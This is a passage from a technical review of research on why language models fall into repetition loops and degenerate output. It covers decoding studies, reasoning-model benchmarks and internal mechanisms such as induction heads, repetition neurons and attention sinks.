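These chains can loop on perfectly ordinary text. Unfamiliar input raises a separate question, because nothing in training directly determines what a network should do with it. Many researchers expected arbitrary and overconfident answers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved toward one fixed answer, which they call the optimal constant solution. It is the answer a network should give if it could not see the input at all:

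f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i).

The sum covers the *N* training examples, *y_i* is the correct answer to example *i*, and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The argmin is the value of *f* that minimizes the average penalty. Under squared error, this is the mean of the correct answers. If a network learns to estimate age from three photographs of people aged 20, 30 and 70, its optimal constant solution is 40. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and next-token prediction, the solution is the frequency of each label. If 70 percent of the training pictures show cats, 20 percent dogs and 10 percent birds, the optimal constant solution gives every picture those probabilities.

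Kang and colleagues traced the effect to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned constants called biases. Training makes the weights respond to the directions that matter for the training examples. Vectors from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. The shrinking grows stronger from layer to layer, until the biases account for most of the output. The researchers calculated what a network would produce if the signal entering a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved a version of this for a simplified class of networks.

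The experiments covered eight datasets, nearly all of them images. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a separate classifier to distinguish each test set from the training data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the constant.

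Images of digits altered deliberately to fool a classifier were an exception. They produced larger internal signals, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs of faces had the same effect. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A very unfamiliar input can thus still strongly activate something the network has learned.

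Whether reversion is harmless depends on what the network learned to predict. In one test, a system earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake and got 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore declined more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier, which had never learned to decline, kept guessing.

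### Do language models revert to common words?

For a model trained to predict the next token, the optimal constant solution would give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. If the model fully reverted to this solution, greedy decoding would repeat the most common token, perhaps a comma or "the", while sampling would produce common words in random order. The same failure could therefore appear as either a loop or word salad. It would also be a clear case of lost competence, because output that doesn't depend on the input can't serve any goal that requires responding to the input.

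The evidence that text generators do this is thin. Kang and colleagues' only text data were Amazon reviews, and the network they tested on them, DistilBERT, classified the reviews rather than generating text. They also kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified, to make the test set less like the training data. Classifiers tend to be less certain about examples they get wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the overall label frequencies.

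The nearest evidence from text generators comes from Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), which surveyed 17 models and found that greedy decoding from random openings tended to reach common tokens such as the line break. Reversion would produce this pattern, but the models were again given only two tokens at a time, and a common token is also a reasonable guess after a meaningless fragment.

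The best-known failures fit the idea poorly. A sentence about "the northern highlands" and remarks on curry in reply to a glitch token are both too specific to be blind guesses. The speech model's gibberish is a mixed case, since a reverting model might write "of the" but not "offensive". Perhaps a network can lose the distant context while still responding to the last few words, which would produce phrases that make sense only locally. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing the network's probabilities during gibberish with the overall token frequencies and with predictions from the last few words alone.

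### Collapse onto an attractor

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, offer a broader account of degeneration that doesn't depend on which words recur. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward and then stays in. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is the state of rest at its lowest point. Du and Tanaka-Ishii propose that a model writing normal text follows a complicated path through its possible states, and that degeneration is a sudden collapse onto a simpler attractor.

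To measure this, they record the log-probabilities that a model gives to every token in the vocabulary at each position in a text. Each such list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are tokens. They then calculate *S*(ε), the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than a distance ε. If

S(ε) ∝ ε^d

as ε becomes small, then *d* is the correlation dimension. For points spread evenly along a line, halving the distance halves the share of close pairs, so *d* is 1. On a flat surface the share falls to a quarter, and *d* is 2. A higher value means that the model's predictions vary in more independent ways and come close to repeating less often.

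Articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have a dimension of about 6.5 when well-trained models process them, compared with around 5 for computer code and usually above 10 for text with its words shuffled. Explicitly repetitive text averaged 1.83. The dimension would be zero if the model's predictions cycled through exactly the same few points, so the predictions may still have been shifting as the text repeated.

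The measure also seems to detect less obvious failures. For 20 general questions, Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared normal answers with answers that were repetitive, incoherent or bland. The normal answers averaged 5.04, the repetitive ones 3.80, the incoherent ones 3.96 and the bland ones 4.51. Perplexity separated the groups less consistently, because it was lower than normal for repetitive and bland answers but higher for incoherent ones.

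However, GPT-4o wrote the bad answers on request, and its imitation of degeneration may differ from the output of a model that has actually broken down. The low score for incoherent text is also hard to reconcile with the high score for shuffled text, since neither makes sense. Word salad from unlucky random draws is probably more like shuffled text, in which case its dimension would rise. "Collapse" would then be a good description of loops but not of some kinds of gibberish.

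A more convincing test used text that the models generated themselves. Eight models continued a list of random English names to a total of about 1,024 tokens. When the supplied list made up half of that length, the dimension of the continuation ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B. The models' ranking by dimension closely matched their ranking on a separate benchmark of long text completion (rank correlation 0.952). But eight models is a small sample, and the match could partly reflect general ability.

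Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe such collapses as generally irreversible, by analogy with abrupt changes in chaotic systems, but they did not try to push a model out of one. At least one loop did end, in Kim and colleagues' speech model, although what followed was not normal speech.

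## Measurements: what models write when good continuations run out

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought repetition loops to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by counting how often a model produced them. They gave GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens under each decoding rule. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times.

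| Source of the text | Texts that end in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, 40 tokens, T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 95% | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Beam search loops less than greedy decoding, but widening the beam reduces looping largely by making the texts shorter. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, the model stopped immediately when beam search kept 64 or more candidates. With 32 candidates, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

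### Human text is not the most probable text

In the perplexity column, the 1.50 for greedy text means that the model gave its tokens a geometric average probability of about 67 percent, compared with about 8 percent for human text. Searching more thoroughly for texts that the model rates even higher than beam search's loops would not lead toward human writing, because those loops are already far more probable than what people write.

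If a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody would expect to see it. Similarly, even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities could have a most probable text that no person would write. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this happens in language because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation, and so keep choosing less predictable, more informative words. The researchers therefore doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also gives immediate repeats a much higher probability than their frequency in human text warrants.

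Sampling from the full vocabulary produced few loops, but the text was too improbable, with almost twice the perplexity of human writing. In the unicorn article, the output included a herd of "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor called Chuperas Omwell. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the combined probability of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which they introduced in this paper, came close to human text in both repetition and perplexity. It scored 0.97 on a metric that combines crowd workers' judgments with the model's probabilities, while sampling from the full vocabulary scored 0.67.

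*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later helped explain why excluding unlikely tokens works. It proved that dropping every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token could occur at that point. This protects against senseless words but not against loops, where each word is possible but the sequence is absurd. Any filter that looks for surprising text also misses loops, as *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) points out.

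### How repetition feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase usually becomes more probable each time it recurs, even if its words were chosen at random. Xu and colleagues measured this self-reinforcement systematically in a model like the one that wrote the crater loop. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

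For example, the method compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". With one earlier copy in the input, more than 90 percent of tokens were more probable than they were the first time. This was true of all three sources, including the random strings. As the number of copies grew, the average probability rose almost steadily and then leveled off.

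The 90 percent figure is the share of tokens whose probability rose at all, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 1 to 90. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of tokens that had both risen in probability and become the model's top choice, since greedy decoding would write those. That share also grew with repetition. Probability rose faster for ordinary sentences than for random strings, and fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, so it produces the text most likely to lead to a repetition loop.

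The ceiling matters even when the system samples. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 50 percent, the model will repeat the whole sentence about once in a thousand tries. At 95 percent per token, the chance of another full copy is 60 percent. At 99 percent it is 90 percent, and a sampled loop would run for about nine more copies on average before it broke.

In these tests, the researchers supplied the copies, so the results mainly concern what sustains a loop. But the effect of a single copy also helps explain how a loop starts. Once a model has written a sentence, most of that sentence's tokens are more probable than before.

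Earlier experiments seemed to show the opposite, because models given repetitive openings went on to write good prose. Xu and colleagues attribute this to sampling. Once the model draws a different word, the new sentence stops matching the earlier copies, so they no longer reinforce it. If so, blocking one token could be enough to end some loops, which would favor a copying rule over a goal as the explanation.

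### From repeated facts to invented ones

A model that has run out of correct answers may repeat itself or make something up. Ivgi and colleagues designed four sets of questions to test which of the two models do. TriviaFacts contains 95 questions with short lists of well-known answers, such as the colors of the Olympic rings. Qampari contains 100 questions whose answers are lists from Wikipedia. FakeQampari replaces the subjects of those questions with invented names, so they have no correct answers. BioGeneration asks for biographies of people at five levels of fame, with 25 people per level.

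The TriviaFacts prompts introduced a list of 25 items, but no question had more than 15 correct answers, so any model that kept listing had to run out of them. The researchers classed each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item, and used greedy decoding for most tests. They compared the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 model families. The eight Pythia models are the most useful for studying the effect of size because they share the same training data and procedure.

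Larger Pythia models repeated less and gave more answers that were correct, but also more that were invented. On FakeQampari, invented answers made up about 15 percent of the output of models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30 percent for larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. The same shift occurred during the pretraining of a single model, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. It mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training text, and later gave more correct and more invented answers.

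Instruction tuning generally had a similar effect. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gave fewer answers of every kind after tuning because it often stopped early or changed the subject. The share of its stated facts that were invented rose only slightly.

Asking for 25 answers creates artificial pressure, so the researchers also removed the number from the prompt. Repeats still fell from 16.4 per question in the smallest Pythia model to 9.7 in the largest, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. When the instruction-tuned models were told to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more than before. Base models given three examples of lists that ended properly did somewhat better, especially Llama 3, which often moved on to a new topic.

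Ivgi and colleagues place patterned text, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter, between repetition and invention. The evidence for this middle position is weaker, because the list tests have no category for such text. Instead, the researchers used a diversity score on the biographies:

D = number of different tokens / total number of tokens.

Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically score between 0.7 and 0.8. The weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and stronger ones declined more slowly. But the score falls for both strict loops and patterned text, so it cannot show that one comes before the other.

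Within a single output, the order reverses, and a model usually gives correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeated ones. Ivgi and colleagues found this order in every combination of dataset and model they tested, and report that it was extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸). Part of the order is unavoidable, since the first item in a list has nothing to repeat. But repeated answers could come before invented ones, so the finding that they usually come after is more informative.

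Random sampling is the usual remedy for loops. When the researchers raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less, but it fabricated more and gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51 percent, greedy decoding always chooses it, but sampling at *T* = 1 misses it about half the time. Nucleus sampling produced the same trade-off. A low loop rate may therefore only mean that the failures are harder to notice.

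The shift also makes failures look more purposeful. A small model that repeats a title and a large model that invents a plausible one have both run out of correct answers, but the invented title looks much more like an attempt to satisfy the user. Nothing in Ivgi and colleagues' results suggests that a goal appeared somewhere between the two. The larger model may just have more material for continuing the list.

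### Loops without missing knowledge

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) accepts the idea that repetition is a learned fallback but argues that several distinct mechanisms sustain it. There is also evidence that models loop even when missing knowledge is not the obvious problem.

Ivgi and colleagues limited their claim to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something. They left for future research the uncertainty that arises when many continuations would be acceptable. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) comes close to testing this second kind by giving models almost no topic. About 6.8 percent of the outputs contained degenerate text, and the repeated phrases averaged 186 characters. The rate was 1.9 percent for DeepSeek models and 10.3 percent for Qwen models. According to the paper, this suggests that degeneration is a systematic part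 of how models behave rather than a result of random decoding errors. The difference between families supports that view, but the prompts gave the models so little to respond to that it is hard to say what knowledge any of them lacked.

Transcription is the opposite case, because the image of the page contains the whole answer. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe 496 documents in Brazilian Portuguese, some handwritten. They counted an output as degenerate if it repeated passages and ran to the length limit. They also scored each model's accuracy, with 1 meaning a perfect transcription.

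| Model, before further training by the researchers | Degenerate outputs | Transcription score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 0.549 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.65% | 0.829 |
| GLM-OCR | 11.69% | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 21.98% | 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 0.214 |

The two worst transcribers looped most, but error rate and looping were only loosely related. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made many errors and rarely looped, while Qwen3-VL-8B was much more accurate and looped about nine times as often. This is evidence against a simple rule that stronger models loop less. The results also qualify the earlier suggestion, based on the low rate of loops in machine translation, that a source text protects against repetition. A source may help less when the model has trouble reading it, and poor legibility could itself be a kind of missing knowledge.

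The researchers work for Dharma-AI, which develops transcription models. The company's two models had the lowest loop rates, 0.4 and 0.2 percent, or two documents and one document out of 496. The paper gives no loop rates for the commercial systems it tested, so it compares those systems only on accuracy and cost.

### Loops in long reasoning

Several instruction-tuned models now loop very little, but severe looping has returned with reasoning models, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark meant to provoke looping. It has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which finds a root by successive approximation. The other four are logic puzzles with many dependent steps, such as moving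 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi or working out which of 30 people in a circle are lying. The instructions tell the model not to skip any step.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, one or more sentences repeat more than a set number of times. The table shows selected results. The two middle columns give rates at a temperature of 0.6 for the models the researchers ran themselves. For the two commercial models at the bottom, they give rates at the default settings.

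| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Either kind, T = 0.1 | Either kind, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 17.1% | 44.9% | 92.1% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 9.1% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 24.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 20.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (reasoning) | 27.8% | 13.4% | 53.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-base (pretrained only) | 20.6% | 0.2% | 37.1% | 19.2% |
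| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 17.9% | 0.0% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 5.0% | 0.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | 4.4% | 0.3% | not tested | not tested |

Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, no base or instruction-tuned model had a looping rate above 2.9 percent, while the reasoning models that the researchers ran themselves ranged from 4.3 to 44.9 percent. Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, although Ivgi and colleagues' lists did show a trend with size. The commercial models did best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, so their rates may not apply to newer models.

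The researchers chose these tasks because they cause loops, so the figures don't show how often models loop in everyday use. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, no model looped on more than three at the same temperature. On 200 graduate-level questions, the highest rate was 7.5 percent. The researchers also applied a mild penalty on repeated tokens to the models they ran themselves, which would probably have looped more without it.

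Higher temperatures usually reduced looping, particularly statement loops. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, whose numerical loops rose from 19.7 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to 38.9 percent at 1. The settings also allowed more candidate tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature was not the only thing that changed.

The numerical results need more caution for another reason. Duan and colleagues say they chose the limit of 500 because no problem requires more digits, but one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions will write 700 zeros, which could count as a numerical loop. The researchers acknowledge that such repetition is often part of the calculation. Statement loops are therefore better evidence of failure.

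### Circular meaning before repeated words

Statement loops seem to begin before any sentence repeats. For each sentence written by two models, Duan and colleagues averaged the vectors that the last layer computed for its tokens. They then sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. Some time before a loop, the model began to cycle through the same few groups, though the wording still varied. Typical sentences from one group were "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

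The researchers describe this as circular meaning that precedes circular text. The sentences they quote fit that description, since the model repeatedly writes that it will try a new approach but doesn't produce one. But many sentences in a group start with the same word, so the method may partly detect similar phrasing rather than similar meaning. Either way, a count of exact repeats would miss the early part of the failure.

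Duan and colleagues used the same vectors to predict loops. They trained a simple classifier that gives each sentence a score, *x_i*, which is higher when the network's internal state resembles its state during a loop. A single high score means little, so they accumulate the scores:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r).

The constant *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. With *r* at 0.2, for example, scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 give running totals of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. An alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

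Across eight models, the alarm came before 64 to 76 percent of statement loops, with an average lead of about 37 to 51 sentences. It also came in 24 to 34 percent of the outputs that never looped. The researchers call these results reliable enough to allow timely intervention, but their test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal outputs. If only 50 of 1,000 problems led to a loop, a system with the rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 74 percent detection and 24 percent false alarms, would catch 37 loops and raise 228 false alarms, so about six in seven alarms would be false.

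The warning is still useful evidence about how loops develop, because something measurable often changes well before the text repeats. That change might be the start of the loop, or it might be a sign that the problem is too hard for the model, since hard problems would produce both more hesitation and more loops.

### The same loop rate from different causes

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes looping outputs in which DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Phi-4 models gave a reason to stop, such as confusion or repetition, and then continued. Qwen3.5 labeled an answer final, then kept repeating the step of finalizing it. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't estimate how common they are. Still, they are a reason not to infer a goal from what a looping model writes about its intentions, because the stated intention to stop had no effect on what followed.

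Token probabilities also do little to identify the cause. Duan and colleagues found that once a loop had started, the top token's probability jumped and the uncertainty over the next token fell almost to zero. This seems to count against a lack of knowledge as the cause, since one might expect that to leave the model unsure of its next token. Ivgi and colleagues anticipate this objection, suggesting that a fallback can raise the probability of its own tokens once it begins, which would hide the uncertainty that caused it. That may be right, but their explanation is then compatible with both high and low confidence, so measuring confidence during the loop cannot test it.

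Self-reinforcement leaves a similar gap, because a lack of further answers and a tendency to copy would produce the same repeats. When a model runs out of answers for a list, the answers it has already written are also the text it is most likely to copy. Xu and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain the underlying causes, which could lie in the network's design or in language itself. Copying circuits inside the network are one possible cause.

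Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the cause of looping because the models differ in too many ways. Two of the reasoning models in LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, are close in size and both learned to imitate a version of DeepSeek-R1. At a temperature of 0.6, the first looped on 62 percent of problems and the second on 15 percent. They started from different networks and imitated different versions of R1, and either difference could explain the gap.

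Duan and colleagues waited until a model had repeated a sentence pattern three times, then inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning in 78 to 80 percent of cases, depending on how much further text they allowed. When they inserted the instruction at the early warning instead, it finished in 84 to 88 percent. In most of these loops, then, the model could still stop when its input changed. But the researchers measured only whether the reasoning ended, so the model may still have been unable to solve the puzzle.

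## Studies of the network's interior: mechanisms behind repetition

Copying may sustain repetition loops. To find the parts of a network that copy, researchers record the numbers it computes as it generates text, then change some of them and see how the text changes. The best understood of these parts is the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

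### How an induction head copies

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted average of the information at those positions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, explains induction with the sequence ABCAB. The model has to predict the token after the second B. A head in an earlier layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for C includes the fact that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head compares the current token with these records. C has the matching record, so it gets most of the attention weight, and the head raises the probability that C comes next.

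Once the model has written C, the same steps produce A, because A followed C the first time. A then produces B, and the text continues as ABCABCABC, with no rule in the circuit to stop it.

Each cycle also adds another match. Suppose a five-token phrase follows 100 tokens of ordinary text, and the head gives matching positions a raw score 3 points higher than other positions. Attention uses the same exponential formula as token choice, so a match counts e³, or about 20, times as much as any other position. After *m* copies of the phrase, the share of the head's attention on the correct continuation is

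share = 20m / (20m + 4m + 100).

This is 16 percent after one copy, 45 percent after five and 69 percent after 20, and it cannot exceed 83 percent. The rise and plateau resemble the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, although these numbers are invented and a real model combines many heads.

Networks acquire this circuit because copying improves their predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models become much better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Switching these heads off, a method called ablation, shows that small attention-only models need them for that ability. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* removed the incentive to copy by training a model without counting its errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted. The model's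 accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66 percent lower than an ordinary model's, and 89 percent lower in a variant of the method.

Induction heads also contribute to normal writing. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied lists of alternatives that name one item twice for a reason. In Llama 2 7B, the induction heads attended strongly to the repeated item in these sentences but not in control sentences, so their activity depends on more than whether a word is repeated.

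There are two limits on what induction heads can explain. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* concludes from ablations in 12 models that learning from a few examples depends mainly on other heads, especially in larger models. Those heads encode the task that the examples demonstrate. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post, warns against judging a head by its behavior on repeated random tokens, a common test for induction. The author suspects that the same head may process context in more complicated ways on natural text, then revert to copying when random text leaves it nothing else to use. This would fit repetition loops well, since a loop also removes most of the variety from the text.

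### Where attention goes during a loop

Attention maps from looping models show a similar narrowing. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models normally concentrate their attention on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once repeated sentences fill the recent text, the attention on it rises abnormally. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes "head locking", in which heads in several layers stay fixed on a short repeated stretch at the end of the output.

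*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a theory, which it calls "induction head toxicity", that links these patterns to the choice of tokens. Under this theory, induction heads come to far outweigh other heads in the scores for the next token. The uncertainty over the next token then falls sharply, as Duan and colleagues observed in the loops they studied.

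Inserting an instruction to conclude ended most of the loops Duan and colleagues tried it on, which suggests that they overstate the difficulty when they call a loop of this kind nearly inescapable. Attention maps are also weak evidence of cause. A model that repeats itself for some other reason would still have a recent context full of repeated tokens, and its attention could fall on them without causing the repetition.

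### The same loop by different routes

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon tested whether all repetition uses the same mechanism. They compared two conditions, mainly in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. In the natural condition, the model continued sentences from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and fell into repetition on 82.5 percent of them. In the other condition, the prompt contained examples that required copying, and the model always repeated.

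| | Natural prompts | Prompts that require copying |
|---|---|---|
| When the behavior develops in training | Early | Gradually, as certain heads specialize |
| Attention heads involved | Many, with no clear circuit | A small, dedicated set |
| Confidence in the next token | High from the first cycles | Low at first, then rises around the second cycle |
| Nucleus sampling after several copies | Often still repeats, but with different words | Repeats nearly the same words |

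In natural loops, the heads attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon interpret this as a fallback for when the model cannot retrieve anything relevant from the context, which agrees with Ivgi and colleagues' account. A well-organized copying circuit therefore seems to explain prompted repetition better than it explains the natural loops that trouble users.

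The separation is incomplete. Confidence was high in both conditions by the later cycles, and the researchers suggest that natural loops may shift toward copying from nearby text. A loop could then start as a fallback and continue through induction. The smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Results for the largest, with 6.9 billion, are less certain because they ran it at reduced numerical precision. Nobody has shown that the distinction holds in large commercial models.

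### Neurons and features that promote repetition

A transformer has feed-forward layers between its attention layers. Each neuron in these layers produces a single number called its activation. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

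For each neuron, they averaged the activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after, then took the difference:

Δ = average activation after − average activation before.

A neuron whose activation averages 0.2 before the repetition starts and 0.9 after scores 0.7. Only a few neurons scored very high, and in Gemma-2B the top four became more active as the repetition continued. The final layer contained the most repetition neurons in every model, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the middle neurons detect a pattern and the final ones make the model copy it.

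They tested this on 100 new repetitive texts per model by setting the activations of the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the repetition had begun. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings, and the text remained grammatical. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers added 1 to the neurons' activations while the models wrote texts that had originally contained no repetition. In one passage about stainless steel sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its sentence normally after the intervention, then began to copy sentences it had written beforehand. The neurons thus seem to promote copying from earlier text rather than the use of particular words.

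However, adding 1 to the activations of random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though fewer than adding 1 to the repetition neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that unstable internal states also contribute to loops. If a fairly arbitrary disturbance can start a loop, looping may be one of the most likely results of damaging a network.

Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained. That figure is hard to interpret as a share of the cause, because switching off these neurons understates their usual role if other parts of the network can produce the same effect.

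The relation between repetition neurons and induction heads is also unclear. In Gemma-2B, both were common in some of the same layers, but in the Pythia and Llama models their positions did not match closely. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found that the effect of repetition neurons on in-context learning depends on their layer. According to the survey on resource consumption, the same paper found that these neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads. If so, they aren't simply defective parts that a developer could delete without side effects.

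A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so other researchers study features, which are patterns of activity that can spread across many neurons. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified features that promote repetition. Activating them increased repetition most in GPT-2 Small and less in larger models. Deactivating them reduced repetition nearly as well as the best method in the comparison. The result supports Hiraoka and Inui's general finding using features instead of neurons, but the weaker effect in larger models suggests that experiments on small models may overstate how easily large ones begin to loop.

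### When a model fails to keep repeating

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by drifting into other text when it should repeat one word. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows two examples from the first version of Llama. In one, a long series of "poem" turned into "poetry" and then "rhyming". In the other, the model switched to a passage about the United States during the Industrial Revolution and soon began repeating its sentences. This drift has attracted attention because it can expose training data.

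Yona and colleagues trace the drift to the attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token absorbs this surplus, and models need this sink to write fluently. This could also partly explain why Kim and colleagues' speech models broke down when they lost the first entry in their memory.

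The network therefore needs a way to identify the first token. In Llama 2, the process has three stages:

1. Heads in the first attention layer give more weight to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this gives its vector a distinctive mark.
2. In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large values to the vector. This greatly increases its norm, or length.
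3. In later layers, the vector with the extreme norm attracts attention.

A long series of identical tokens disrupts the first stage. The heads favor tokens that differ from the current one, but almost every token is another copy. Their output is nearly the same as if the token had attended only to itself, so the model marks the repeated tokens as first tokens too. The norms of the repeated tokens grow with the number of copies until they approach that of the actual first token, and the later layers then give these tokens far too much attention.

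### Why a thousand copies can look like one

Yona and colleagues also prove that this confusion becomes complete in the limit. Consider a fixed instruction of *k* tokens followed by *n* copies of one word. If a head gave every position equal weight, the instruction's share of its attention would be

k / (k + n).

If all attention weights were equal, a five-token instruction would receive about 0.5 percent of the attention in a prompt with 1,000 copies of a token. A real model's weights are not equal, but its attention scores stay within fixed limits, so the instruction's share still approaches zero as the number of copies, *n*, grows. The usual methods of encoding position change how much weight a token gets but not the information it passes on, so the weighted average of a thousand identical copies is the same as a single copy.

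According to the theorem, the vector for the last copy converges to the vector the word would have if nothing came before it. In the limit, the instruction to repeat the word has no effect on that vector. This may be why the continuation can be about almost anything, since many texts could follow a single opening word.

The proof builds on work by Barbero and colleagues (2024), who showed that different inputs with long repetitions can end in almost identical vectors, an effect called representational collapse. It comes from the transformer's design rather than from anything a particular model has learned, so better training data alone would not remove it.

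How soon the convergence matters in practice depends on the model and the word. Yona and colleagues saw it in the first layer of Llama 2 with 500 copies of words such as "cat" and "dog". But repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create a sink in that model. These tokens may need more copies than the researchers tried, or some other mechanism may prevent the sink from forming.

### Ablation and repair

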